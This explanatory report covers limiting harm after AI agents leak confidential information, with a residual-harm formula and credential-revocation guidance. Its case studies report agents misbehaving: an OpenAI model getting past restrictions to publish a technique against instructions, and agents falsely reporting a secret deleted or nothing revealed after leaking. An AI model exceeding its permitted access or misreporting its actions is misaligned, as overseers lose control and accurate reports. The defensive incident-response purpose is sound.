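# Limiting the damage after an AI agent discloses confidential information

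## What an agent's disclosure is and what a response can change

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools such as email, code repositories and web services. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. To do useful work, the agent needs access to the principal's mailbox, files and accounts, and much of what these contain is confidential. A disclosure occurs when the agent makes confidential information available to anyone not entitled to it, even if that person never reads it. This can happen during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved.

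The response is the work of limiting harm after the disclosure. It can cut off further access and recover some copies. It can also make a leaked password useless by having it changed, but it can't do the same for a leaked diagnosis. How much it achieves depends on how the information got out and who has it now.

### How an agent comes to release information

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes how an agent works. A user makes a request, such as to answer the first email in the inbox. The software around the model assembles a prompt from that request, the system's policies, the state from earlier steps and a description of each available tool. The model then proposes tool calls, and a separate program, the runtime, carries them out, opening the email, checking the calendar and drafting the reply. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes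 this as a loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating the state, which runs until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The same loop that reads a private mailbox can also send mail, so a single tool call can send anything the agent has read to an outsider.

Whether a release counts as a disclosure depends on the recipient as much as on the item. The usual framework is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) illustrates it with medical data, which a patient may share with a physician but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer. A list of secret items is therefore not enough to keep an agent safe. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a human-resources employee asked an agent running a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,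 to send an update on a job candidate, drawing on Gmail and Google Docs. The agent found a background-check record and sent it to the hiring manager, who was a proper recipient for the update but did not need the record.

### Four routes

An agent can disclose confidential information by sending a document to the wrong audience. For example, it might send the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended, including a supplier, when the minutes include a proposal to end that supplier's contract.

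This route has the best evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. The institutes gave three unnamed large models 12 routine office and customer-service tasks with no attacker present, and each institute built its own test environment. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the environment. In a few runs of an onboarding task, the agent guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up, and got the company's domain wrong. Agents can also disclose sensitive information as part of a larger document or message. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested a group of live agents for two weeks. One agent refused a stranger's direct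 request for a Social Security number in an email, then handed over the whole email with the number in it. The study was designed to show that such failures exist and does not estimate how often they occur.

**An open place.** An agent asked to share a holiday rota sets the entire staff folder to "anyone with the link".

Baek and colleagues tested this route with a task that required moving build settings from a private code repository to a public one, in files that contained live passwords and keys. Two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job correctly, but none of the three was fully safe in more than 10% of runs. A principal who checks only that the job is done would see nothing wrong.

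**An outside service.** An agent booking a hotel types the reason for the trip, a custody hearing, into the box for special requests.

An agent can disclose information through what it clicks as well as what it types. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay with two agent frameworks and three models, for a total of 1,080 runs, and gave the agents information about the user that the tasks did not require. An agent looking for glucose test strips might search for strips "for recently divorced women", or it might type nothing personal and click a filter labelled "Recently Divorced". The site's operator can log both the search and the click. Disclosure through clicks and scrolling was five times as common as disclosure through text. The models (gpt-4o, o3 and o4-mini) are old, and the counts may not carry over to newer ones, but a site can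 log an agent's clicks whichever model it uses.

An agent can cause a disclosure by giving advice that a person follows. For example, an agent might assure an engineer that a draft patent application is safe to post on a public forum, and the engineer then posts it.

In this case the agent calls no tool. Baek and colleagues and Roh and colleagues both look for leaks in what the agent itself wrote, sent or clicked, so their figures exclude this route, and its frequency is unknown. The response also changes, because the agent's record of tool calls won't show the disclosure, the evidence is in a conversation, and only the engineer or the forum can take the post down.

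### Who could see it, who did, and what copies exist

A responder needs to find out who *could* see the item, who *did* see it, and what copies exist. Recipient lists, channel membership and sharing settings show who could see it. Access logs, which usually belong to whoever hosts the item, show who did. Copies are the hardest to determine, because they can be held by people and systems the principal has never heard of.

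Suppose an agent posts a salary file in a company chat channel with 40 members at 10:00 and deletes the post at 10:25. The membership list shows who could have seen the post, and the chat service's log shows that six members opened the file. Two of the six saved it, and one of those two forwarded it to a private address. The service had already emailed a preview to members who were away. Deleting the post kept anyone who joined the channel later from seeing it, but didn't affect what the six had read or remove the saved files and previews. The exposure window is the time from the leak until the item becomes useless or inaccessible. It closed at 10:25 for the channel but is still open for every copy.

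If the log is missing, the responder should treat all 40 people as possible readers. If the log shows six openings, that number is a minimum, since somebody may have read the file over a colleague's shoulder or in the emailed preview.

With email, deletion may not achieve even the first of these things, because the recipient's mailbox has its own copy. An agent can also be mistaken about what it has deleted. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure, it wiped its local mail set-up instead, which cut off only its own access, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

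The agent also accumulates copies. The agents in that study ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps a long-term memory file and a daily log and lets the agent search both. An item removed from the chat channel may remain in those files, and the agent could repeat it. The agent is also an unreliable source for the inventory. When a researcher asked one of these agents for every email received in a 12-hour window, it listed six, then 18 when asked to check again.

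The US Federal Trade Commission's guide for businesses, *Data Breach Response* (2023), names places to look for copies outside the organisation: search engines, which store pages for a time after the original is gone, and other websites, such as archives. The business has to ask each of them to remove its copy. The guide also recommends reviewing the logs to find out who had access at the time of the breach and who has it now.

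### The order of a response

Most guidance on security incidents is written with intruders in mind. The standard American text is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), and every example of an incident in its introduction involves an attacker. Its definition of an incident is wider and includes violations of an organisation's own security policies, so it covers a leak by the organisation's own agent. Such a leak differs from an intrusion mainly in how it can be detected. The agent typically uses permissions it properly holds, so an alarm tuned to unauthorised access may never sound.

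Adapted to an agent's leak, the steps run roughly as follows.

| Step | What it involves | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the leak and confirm what left | The principal, the agent, a host, or a recipient who speaks up |
| Contain | Pause the agent, close the link, stop queued messages | The principal or a host; the agent, if it has the permission |
| Preserve logs | Save the record of what the agent did and who opened the item | The principal for its own systems, each host for its own |
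| Neutralize | Make the item useless, for instance by cancelling a password | The principal or the service that accepts the password; the agent, if it has the permission |
| Retrieve copies | Take down posts, clear caches, delete or return files | Hosts and recipients; the principal and the agent can ask |
| Notify | Tell the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities | The principal; an agent can prepare the draft |
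| Review | Find the cause and change permissions, instructions or tests | The principal; a regulator may investigate on its own account |

The principal appears in almost every row, but once information has left its systems, the principal can retrieve copies only with the cooperation of others or some legal power over them. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with service providers specify in advance who does what in an incident and who has authority to act. A host that already has permission to shut off a shared folder can do so while the principal is still looking for the right person to call.

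Detection should rely on records of what the agent did, because the agent's own account is poor evidence. Baek and colleagues describe a run in which an agent handling a refund correctly concluded that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them and reported that it had revealed nothing. In such a case, the tool-call record and the sent message show the disclosure, but a reviewer who read only the agent's closing summary would miss it.

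For containment, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a simple measure, the time to contain:

TTC = t_contain − t_start

where t_start is the moment the incident begins and t_contain the moment an automatic cut-off or a human operator stops it. They suggest reporting the median over repeated drills together with the slowest cases. It is a useful number for comparing set-ups, but it measures how fast the agent stops, which is a different thing from the exposure window. An operator who halts an agent within a minute of its publishing a password, and cancels the password two days later, has an excellent TTC and a window of two days.

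### Where the steps conflict

The order in the table is not strict, and some steps, most clearly deletion, can interfere with others. On many services, deleting a file also deletes the record of who opened it, so a hasty deletion can destroy the only evidence of who read it. Under the FTC guide, a business should both remove improperly posted information immediately and preserve forensic evidence. A responder can do both by first restricting access, which stops new readers and usually keeps the history intact, then exporting the log, and only then deleting the file.

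Shutting down an agent raises a similar problem. The FTC advises businesses to take affected equipment offline but leave it switched on until forensic experts arrive. Many agents run in temporary workspaces that vanish when the session ends, so the equivalent is to cut the agent's network access and take a snapshot before ending the session. Cancelling a password rarely erases the record of its earlier use, so there is little reason to delay it for the investigation, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's response plan accordingly puts it before the snapshot.

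Preserved evidence, such as a full log of the agent's messages, is another copy of the leaked item, and an investigation may spread it to people who had never seen it. Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting incident records to authorised staff. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would log the content of tool calls as hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that the agent sent a particular file, without keeping the file in the log. But if nobody has kept a copy of a message, an investigator cannot recover its contents from the hash, and for a message the agent composed on the spot, those contents may be what the responder needs to know.

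Notifying people early lets them protect themselves sooner, but it can also hamper an investigation, so the FTC recommends agreeing the timing with law enforcement. A request to delete carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since it may draw a recipient's attention to an attachment they had not looked at. This is seldom a good reason to stay silent, but it is a reason to word the request carefully and to close whatever access the principal controls before sending it.

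Two questions remain open. The practical one is how much of the harm each measure can repair, for which kinds of information, and how quickly. The other is whether a good repair should change anyone's judgement of the agent's original action.

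## Secrets that can be made worthless and facts that stay known

How much a response can repair depends first on how the leaked item causes harm. A credential is a string, such as a password, that a system accepts as proof of permission. An API key is a credential that one program presents to another. A stranger who finds a company's API key for a cloud service can run up a bill or copy a database until the company cancels the key. After that, the service rejects the key, so the stranger can't use it even though they still know it.

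A disclosed diagnosis does harm through the people who learn it. An employer who learns that a candidate has epilepsy may quietly choose someone else, and the candidate has no system she could ask to reject the fact. A journalist's source is in danger once her employer knows she was the source. Colleagues or relatives can treat someone differently once they know her bank balance.

Neutralizing a leaked item means making it harmless even though people still know it. A leaked fact is permanently exposed if nothing done later can stop it from causing harm. To tell which kind of item has leaked, a responder can ask what must continue for it to cause harm, and who can stop that. The API key can cause harm only while the cloud service accepts it, and the company can revoke it within minutes. The diagnosis can cause harm as long as people know it, which no one can undo.

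Cancelling a key only prevents later use. A thief who used the key before the company cancelled it may have copied customer records, and those records stay leaked. Many files also mix replaceable secrets with facts that stay known. A bank can change the account number on a leaked statement but not the list of payments, so a responder has to sort the contents of each file item by item.

### The cases between

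Most confidential information lies somewhere between an API key and a diagnosis.

Payment card numbers, like API keys, can be cancelled and replaced after a leak. The bank that issued the card can stop honouring the number and send a new card, though the user may wait a few days for it and have to update some subscriptions. Some payment services prepare for leaks. techAU's *Grok Bot can now go shopping with your money* describes how this works for Grok Bot, a personal agent from Elon Musk's AI company. The user approves each purchase, and the payment firm Stripe can then issue a virtual card that works once. The agent never sees the real card, and if it leaks the virtual card's number after the payment, the user has nothing to cancel. But if the agent leaks a record of what the user bought, a new card number doesn't help.

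Some information loses most of its value on a set date. A listed company's quarterly results are worth a great deal to a trader the day before publication and very little the day after. If an agent leaks them on a Monday morning and publication is due on Thursday, the company can publish on Monday afternoon instead. This ends the trader's advantage three days early, but it doesn't reverse any trades made on Monday morning.

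The owner of a leaked plan can change it so that the leaked version is no longer true. If an agent posts the route of a van carrying cash, the security firm can pick another route. The owner then has to use its second-best plan, which is only slightly worse for the van but much worse for a retailer that has already signed a lease. Changing the plan also doesn't hide the intention behind it. A rival who has read that a firm means to enter the Spanish market still knows this after the firm moves the launch from March to June.

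Many institutions treat national identity numbers as credentials, although the numbers work badly as secrets. In the United States, a Social Security number helps an impostor open a credit account because some lenders treat knowing the number as a sign of identity. Most of the harm would end if every lender stopped doing this, but the holder can't make them stop, and the government rarely replaces numbers. She can ask the credit bureaus to block new accounts in her name, but this protects her only with lenders who check with the bureaus.

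If a copy of someone's fingerprint leaks, she can delete the print from her phone and go back to a passcode, but she can't change the fingerprint itself. Every other system that relies on it, now or in twenty years, such as an office door lock, stays open to misuse until its operator acts. Police and border agencies also use fingerprints to identify people, and she can't stop that.

Much like a diagnosis, a trade secret such as a recipe or a manufacturing process stays known once it is disclosed. It is valuable because competitors don't know it. A court may order a recipient not to use the secret, but an engineer who has understood a better process can't unlearn it. Publication can also end the secret's legal status as a trade secret. The owner's loss is limited mainly because processes go out of date.

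Leaks of different kinds of information, from card numbers to trade secrets, differ in how much anyone can still do about them, but this doesn't rank them by seriousness. A stolen API key can ruin a small firm over a weekend, while a leaked diagnosis may reach only people who already knew.

### A formula for what remains

Residual harm is the harm that remains after every available repair. For a single leaked item:

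residual harm = harm before the response + (1 − e) × harm that would have followed

The last term is an estimate of the further harm the item would have done if nobody had responded. The number e is the share of that harm the response prevents. It ranges from 0, where none of the harm can be prevented, to 1, where all of it can.

When e is 1, the second part of the formula vanishes and only the harm done before the response is left, so nearly everything depends on speed. When e is 0, the residual harm is the same whether the principal acts within a minute or within a month. For values in between, the formula also gives the price of delay. Suppose an item is doing harm at a rate of h per hour. If the responder waits another hour, that hour's harm happens in full, whereas a prompt response would have prevented a share e of it. So:

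cost of one hour's delay = e × h

A responder who can do only one thing at a time should start with the item that has the largest e × h, which may not be the item that does the most harm overall. This assumes that e stays constant. If people are still making copies, e falls over time and delay does more harm than calculated here.

Suppose a small software company asks its agent to send a supplier the notes of a planning meeting. At 09:00 the agent emails 30 people at the supplier a folder that also contains an API key for the company's cloud hosting, the plan for its next product, and a support request in which a customer mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. The company notices at 13:00 and responds at once. The harms are in arbitrary units.

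| Item | Harm before 13:00 | Harm that would have followed | e | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 5 | 95 | 1 | 5 + 0 × 95 = 5 |
| Product plan | 10 | 50 | 0.6 | 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30 |
| Diagnosis | 20 | 40 | 0.1 | 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56 |
| Total | 35 | 185 | | 91 |

The company cancels the key, so e is 1. It can change the product's launch date and price but not its design, so e is 0.6. For the diagnosis, a few recipients will delete the folder before opening it, so e is perhaps 0.1.

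Without a response, the leak would have done 220 units of harm. The key was the largest threat at 09:00, accounting for 100 of those units. The response reduces the total to 91 units, of which 56 come from the diagnosis and the smallest share comes from the key.

The company could truthfully report that it had prevented 59% of the harm, but the response spared the customer only 4 of her 60 units. The key and the plan were the company's secrets and the diagnosis was hers, so a single percentage obscures how little the response helped her. It is better to apply the formula separately to each party harmed.

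The benefit of responding faster is just as uneven. If harm builds up evenly through the morning, a response at 10:00 would have prevented a further 3.75 units of harm for the key, 4.5 for the plan and 1.5 for the diagnosis. That is three-quarters of the remaining harm for the key, but less than 3% for the diagnosis.

The formula's weak point is the harm that would have followed, because nobody observes it. The people who carried out the response usually estimate it, and they have a reason to make it large. If e is 1 and a company claims its leaked key would have done 950 units of harm instead of 95, the company appears to have prevented far more, though the residual harm is still 5. An outsider should ask what the key could open and check the logs for attempts to use it.

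### Shane Mac's bank balances

In October 2026 several outlets reported that an AI agent had leaked personal finances. Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, ran two agents on Grok Bot. He had given "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts and linked "Chief of Staff" to his company's Slack. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, an employee alerted him to a Slack message that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on a house, and regular charges for Netflix and car insurance. Mac had thought that his personal and work set-ups were separate.

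Reports differ on how the message got there. Mint reported that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote in a follow-up post that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". The Austrian newspaper Heute, relaying the German magazine t3n, reported that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. That agent treated the executives' channel as a sensible place for the report because the finance agent had the title of CFO. Heute also quoted Mac as writing that nobody had prompted the Slack post. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to the two agents sharing one cloud computer.

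These accounts are partly compatible. According to techAU, Grok Bot gives each account a single cloud computer, where the user's agents can hand work to one another. The finance agent could have passed on its report that way, and either agent could then have picked the wrong channel. The accounts conflict on whether Mac had given any instruction that led to the post. His follow-up post came later and is probably better informed, but neither he nor the company appears to have published a log that would settle the question. The answer matters a good deal for preventing another leak, but it doesn't change what his colleagues now know.

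Mac's agent had no bank password to leak. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) explains that Grok reads accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, and doesn't receive the user's bank login. The user can also disconnect an account. According to Heute, Mac switched off all his personal connections for the time being after the incident. This prevents another leak of the same sort, but other executives had already had about two hours to read the message.

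The exact balance will be out of date by the next payday, so e is slightly above zero. A colleague who saw it will still know roughly what the boss has in the bank and what he is spending on his house. The employee's alert also seems to have included a screenshot. If it did, a copy existed outside the channel before Mac knew of the leak.

A refund would not have helped either. In late August, a Tesla-focused account on X suggested giving Grok Bot access to its bank accounts, and Musk replied that his company would repay any mistake in full. Clubic's *Grok s'invite dans vos comptes bancaires pour gérer vos finances* points out that the terms of use contain no such guarantee and make the user responsible for what the agent does. It also cites Rasa Jurgutytė, a security researcher at Cybernews, who said weeks before Mac's message appeared that Musk could repay lost money but could never undo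 the disclosure of a balance or a transaction history.

### A training technique in a public pull request

The second case concerns know-how. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model developed a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small one. OpenAI calls the technique PowerCool.

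OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results as a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in a public GitHub repository. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past restrictions meant to block outside access, and opened a pull request describing the technique.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but it says several participants had already seen it and used the approach in their own entries. Six successive record-setting submissions, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the pull request.

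One of the six can be partly checked. OpenAI attributes the 2,930-step record to Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published two months before OpenAI's post, confirms the record and the model. It also lists a power setting for the learning rate among the ingredients of the winning run, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim. But it doesn't name OpenAI's pull request, and it thanks other contributors for the methods behind the run. The evidence that others used the technique is therefore mainly OpenAI's own statement and the citations it lists. A citation shows that an entrant knew of the request, but not how much of the improvement came from it.

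For the formula, a few early readers are enough to push e close to zero. Closing a pull request on GitHub takes the proposal out of consideration but normally leaves the page readable, and even removing the page completely would not have helped with entrants who had already understood the idea. One of those entrants was an AI agent, Opus, which could pick up a leaked technique during its ordinary work because Prime Intellect had given its agents access to the contest's current pull requests.

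The harm here was probably small. OpenAI reports no commercial loss and described the technique publicly in July. It was concerned that the model had got round its restrictions. If a valuable manufacturing process had been disclosed in the same way, the page would have been closed, but several competitors would already have known the process.

### Neutralizing at a price

One objection to this distinction is that almost any disclosure can be neutralized by someone willing to pay. A newspaper can help an exposed source find a new job in another city. A company can redesign a product after a rival has seen the plans. On this view, a leaked API key and a leaked diagnosis differ only in how much the repair costs, and exposure is called permanent when nobody wants to pay for the repair.

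A British case illustrates this, though it involved no AI agent. In February 2022, a staff member at the UK Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet outside government. It appeared to cover about 150 applicants to a relocation scheme for Afghans, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. But it held the data of more than 18,000 people seeking to move to the UK, according to Markson (2026), in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*. Many had worked with British forces, and they were trying to escape Taliban rule. The ministry could not make their names worthless to anyone who held the list.

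Instead, the ministry set up a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, to move people and so reduce the security risks the leak had created. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) gives an estimate of 7,355 people eligible for resettlement as a direct result of the breach. The ministry put the past and future cost of resettling them at around £850 million, or roughly £116,000 a person.

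In one sense this is neutralizing. Someone in Kabul may still have the list, but a family the ministry has moved to Britain is largely beyond their reach. So the objection is partly right, because e is fixed at zero for very few leaked facts, and enough money and effort will often raise it.

But relocation is slow. By June 2025, more than three years after the leak, 3,383 people had arrived under the scheme, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. That is fewer than half of those eligible, and everyone still waiting remained exposed to whatever danger the list had created. Unlike a company that replaces a leaked key and carries on as before, a family that relocates gives up its home and livelihood, and may leave behind relatives who share the name on the list.

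British taxpayers bear the financial cost, and its size is uncertain. In a notice titled *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach*, the National Audit Office said the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately and had not provided enough evidence to give confidence in the £850 million estimate, which excludes legal costs and compensation claims.

The Afghans on the list bear most of the remaining burden. According to a timeline by the advocacy group AfghanEvac (2026), a superinjunction was in force from September 2023 to July 2025. This court order forbade reporting on both the leak and the order itself, so the press could not warn the people on the list. Protection also depended on officials deciding who qualified. The House of Commons Defence Committee found in July 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's summary, that the government had wrongly refused relocation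 to Afghans who had worked with UK forces and left them facing years of danger. Those refusals were separate from the leak, but they show how an expensive remedy can miss people who need it.

A high e is therefore good only if the repair itself imposes little burden. The formula should be used with that burden, in money and hardship, listed beside the residual harm, along with who bears it. An extra repair is worth making only if its burden is smaller than the harm it prevents, which is the increase in e multiplied by the harm that would have followed. Relocating a person whose life is in danger can easily pass that test, even if it costs £116,000 and the person loses their home. Many leaked facts won't justify anything so drastic.

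In the two agent cases, the party that put the agent to work also suffered the leak. Mac had connected the agent to his own accounts, and OpenAI was running its own model. The customer in the invented leak had no say in whether the company used an agent. Suppose the company offers to pay for her to move to a town where nobody knows about her illness, and that moving would raise e from 0.1 to 0.5. Her residual harm would fall by 16 units, from 56 to 40. But if leaving her job and her friends does her 30 units of harm, she ends up 14 units worse off than if she had stayed, even though the company could report a higher e.

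## Revoking and replacing leaked credentials

In the hypothetical leak to a supplier, the company cancelled its API key at 13:00 and prevented all further harm from the key. The example depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the company knew the key was in the folder, it could cancel the key without breaking its own software, and no thief had already used the key to set up another way in.

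Revoking a credential makes it stop working. Rotating it takes longer because the owner has to issue a new credential, move every legitimate user to it and then revoke the old one.

### The procedure

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, described the theft of an API key through an agent. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the app, which an AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server and asked an agent for the API key it used to reach its model. Over the next three weeks, the intruder ran up about $600,000 in model usage, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

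The responder's first task is to list every credential in the leaked material. METR rotated all the credentials on the server, although its investigation found that the intruder had stolen only one. Rotating them all was sensible because people tend to store credentials together.

The list should also cover older versions of the material. Programmers keep code in Git, which saves every earlier state of a project, so a key deleted from the current version remains in earlier ones. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of this by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an AI agent access to it without a specialised scanner. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service,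 that had been removed in the next saved change.

NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group concerned with the credentials that software uses, recommends searching prompt logs and agent traces for the leaked value. It also recommends cancelling any sessions or further tokens obtained with the leaked credential, since these may keep working after the original is revoked.

The responder then needs to know what each credential gives access to. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the code of about 10 million websites and found 1,748 credentials that still worked. Of these, 119 were for GitHub, and together they gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Individual GitHub credentials gave access to anywhere from zero to 3,496 repositories, so an average would be little help in assessing a particular one.

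Owners can be wrong about what a leaked credential gives access to. Demir and colleagues warned a developer whose firmware runs in the radio transmitters of drones and toys about exposed credentials. The developer replied that the credentials could only read public repositories, then checked and found that they gave full access. Anyone holding them could have altered software on its way to manufacturers. The developer revoked the credentials, reviewed the change history and found no tampering.

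The next steps are to revoke or restrict the leaked credential and replace it in every program that relied on it. The replacement should have only the permissions those programs need.

The responder then reads the log of everything done with the credential between the leak and its revocation. The log can be hard to interpret because a thief with a valid key signs in the same way as the owner's software, without triggering alarms for failed logins. The theft was also harder to spot at METR because its staff were used to evaluations with heavy model usage and to streams of spurious error messages. The credits were free, so there was no bill to reveal the theft, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

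Finally, the responder looks for anything the intruder created. METR's intruder had added an SSH key, a credential for remote login, and could have used it to return to the server after METR cancelled the API key. In October 2026, intruders used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, to enter its customers' systems. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that in one of those systems they planted new secrets that would have worked until 2028. Microsoft (2026) describes another intruder who tried to attach new credentials to an application's account, to keep access if the owners recovered the stolen user accounts. The attempt failed only because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions.

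A responder should list every key, account and administrator role created since the leak and remove those that nobody can explain. The search has to start from the moment of the leak because an intruder may have had access for weeks before anyone noticed.

### Whether to revoke before replacing

Published instructions differ on whether to revoke a leaked credential before or after creating its replacement. For a leaked GitLab token, the security company RedHunt Labs lists immediate revocation as the first step and replacement as the fourth. For leaked AWS keys, the SANS Internet Storm Center recommends generating new keys and then deactivating the old ones.

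Revoking first stops the thief at once, along with every program that uses the key. Replacing first keeps the programs running, but the thief can carry on until the replacement is in place. Suppose the replacement takes r hours, an outage costs c per hour, and the expected harm from leaving the key active is h per hour:

cost of revoking first = c × r

cost of replacing first = h × r

The responder should revoke first whenever h is larger than c. The time r does not affect this choice, though the wrong choice does more damage when r is long.

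For example, a shop might lose $2,000 an hour while its payment system is down, and a thief with the payment key might do $20,000 of damage. If the agent published the key and the chance of misuse is 50% in any hour, the expected loss from leaving it active is $10,000 an hour, so the shop should revoke the key immediately. If the agent emailed the key to the shop's own accountant, the chance might be one in a thousand, which makes the expected loss $20 an hour. The shop can then leave the key active and take the afternoon to replace it properly.

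The estimate of h is the weak point because theft doesn't happen at a steady rate. A thief can copy a whole database in the first few minutes, so for a key on a public page it is safer to assume that h is high.

A responder can often replace a leaked key without interrupting the programs that use it, because many services let an account hold two valid keys at once. The new key can then go live before the old one stops working. The owner may also be able to restrict the leaked key, for instance so that it works only from the company's own network. Both steps are quick only if the company already has a list of the programs that depend on each key.

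Shutting down whole services can be expensive and is far more disruptive than cancelling one key. After the October intrusion, ConnectWise suspended its cloud backup service and two others, and expected recovery to take several days. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in June 2026 because an intruder had planted malicious code in them. Other organisations' automated jobs that used one of those repositories stopped working.

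In the Microsoft case, the intruder apparently used credentials stolen a month earlier, which the company seems never to have rotated. Rotating them in May would probably have disrupted far fewer people than closing 73 repositories in June.

### Secret scanning and the unprotected interval

Some leaked credentials are revoked without any action by the owner. Secret-scanning software searches text for strings shaped like credentials, such as live secret keys for the payment firm Stripe, which begin with "sk_live", and the identifiers that come with many AWS keys, which begin with "AKIA". Some scanners then test whether a key works by sending the service a harmless request.

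GitHub scans public repositories for leaked credentials for free and alerts the owner. It also reports some kinds of key to the company that issued them. Google Cloud can disable such a key automatically. AWS quarantines the key by attaching a policy that removes its most dangerous permissions. The key still works for other purposes, so the owner has to revoke it.

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of how quickly leaked credentials are used. Codatus, which ran the test, is developing a paid service that warns companies when a repository's settings change, so it has an interest in alarming results. It put a live AWS key in each of 75 private repositories, made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, and logged every use of the keys.

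| Time since the repository became public | What happened |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | The shortest exposures ended; no outsider ever used these keys |
| 6 minutes | An outsider used a key for the first time |
| About 8 minutes | Most first visits took place |
| 4.5 to 9 hours | AWS quarantined the keys |

The unprotected interval runs from the first use to the quarantine:

shortest: 4 h 30 min − 6 min = 4 h 24 min

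longest: 9 h − 6 min = 8 h 54 min

A stranger could therefore have used a key with its full permissions for most of a working day. GitHub's scanner reported the keys as soon as the repositories became public, according to Codatus, so the delay seems to have come after the report.

Outsiders used the keys 139 times in all, and 38 of those uses came after Codatus had made the repository private again. Hiding a repository keeps new readers out but does nothing about a key that someone has already copied. (Copies of the repository itself can survive as well.)

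Most of this activity only checked that the keys worked. One operation made 126 of these checks, and another visitor made eight with a standard scanner. Only five uses went further, when a single visitor listed the servers and databases in the accounts behind two of the repositories. Adding up the repositories each visitor touched gives at most 42, so outsiders left at least 33 of the 75 keys alone. The test is good evidence that strangers find keys within minutes, but weaker evidence of how many would steal something, because the keys were bait and gave access to little.

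Scanning also helps only in the places it covers. If an agent emails a key to a supplier, GitHub's scanning won't detect it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that about 28% of incidents arose entirely outside code repositories, in places such as chat and ticketing tools. It also reports that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic check for whether they work. An ordinary password has no distinctive format and may belong to any of many systems.

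Many strings that look like leaked credentials are false alarms. Demir and colleagues found 1.9 million strings resembling GitHub credentials on websites, but only 119 worked. A company that issues API keys can check a suspicious string against its own records before revoking a key, so automatic revocation suits API keys much better than passwords.

### Attackers in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024, two years before the Codatus test, the security firm Clutch left AWS keys in a range of public places. Attackers used the keys on GitHub and on Docker Hub, a library of packaged software, within a few minutes, but took hours on several other sites, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). In a similar test by Idan Ben Ari of the firm Cybenari, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, attackers used keys on GitHub after about two minutes and keys on Docker Hub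 after about seven days, and nobody ever used those on GitLab. The two Docker Hub results differ so much that no single figure deserves much trust, but strangers found the keys on GitHub within minutes in all three tests.

The larger change is in how quickly an attacker can use a key after finding it. In November 2026 Microsoft reported a case in which an AI agent searched GitHub for leaked secrets, signed in with one of them and began taking data from the company's Azure Key Vault, where it kept further secrets. The sequence took five minutes. When some of its requests failed, the agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

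Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was a single observed case, not an average. Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, an open-source security testing framework, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft tied the case only to agent software in general.

The five-minute figure shows that an agent can exploit a key almost as soon as it finds it, whereas a human attacker might have been asleep or busy with another victim. A quarantine that arrives after four and a half hours would have been too late to help here. The figure doesn't show that attackers now find new leaks sooner, because the five minutes began with the agent's search, and the key may have been on GitHub for years by then.

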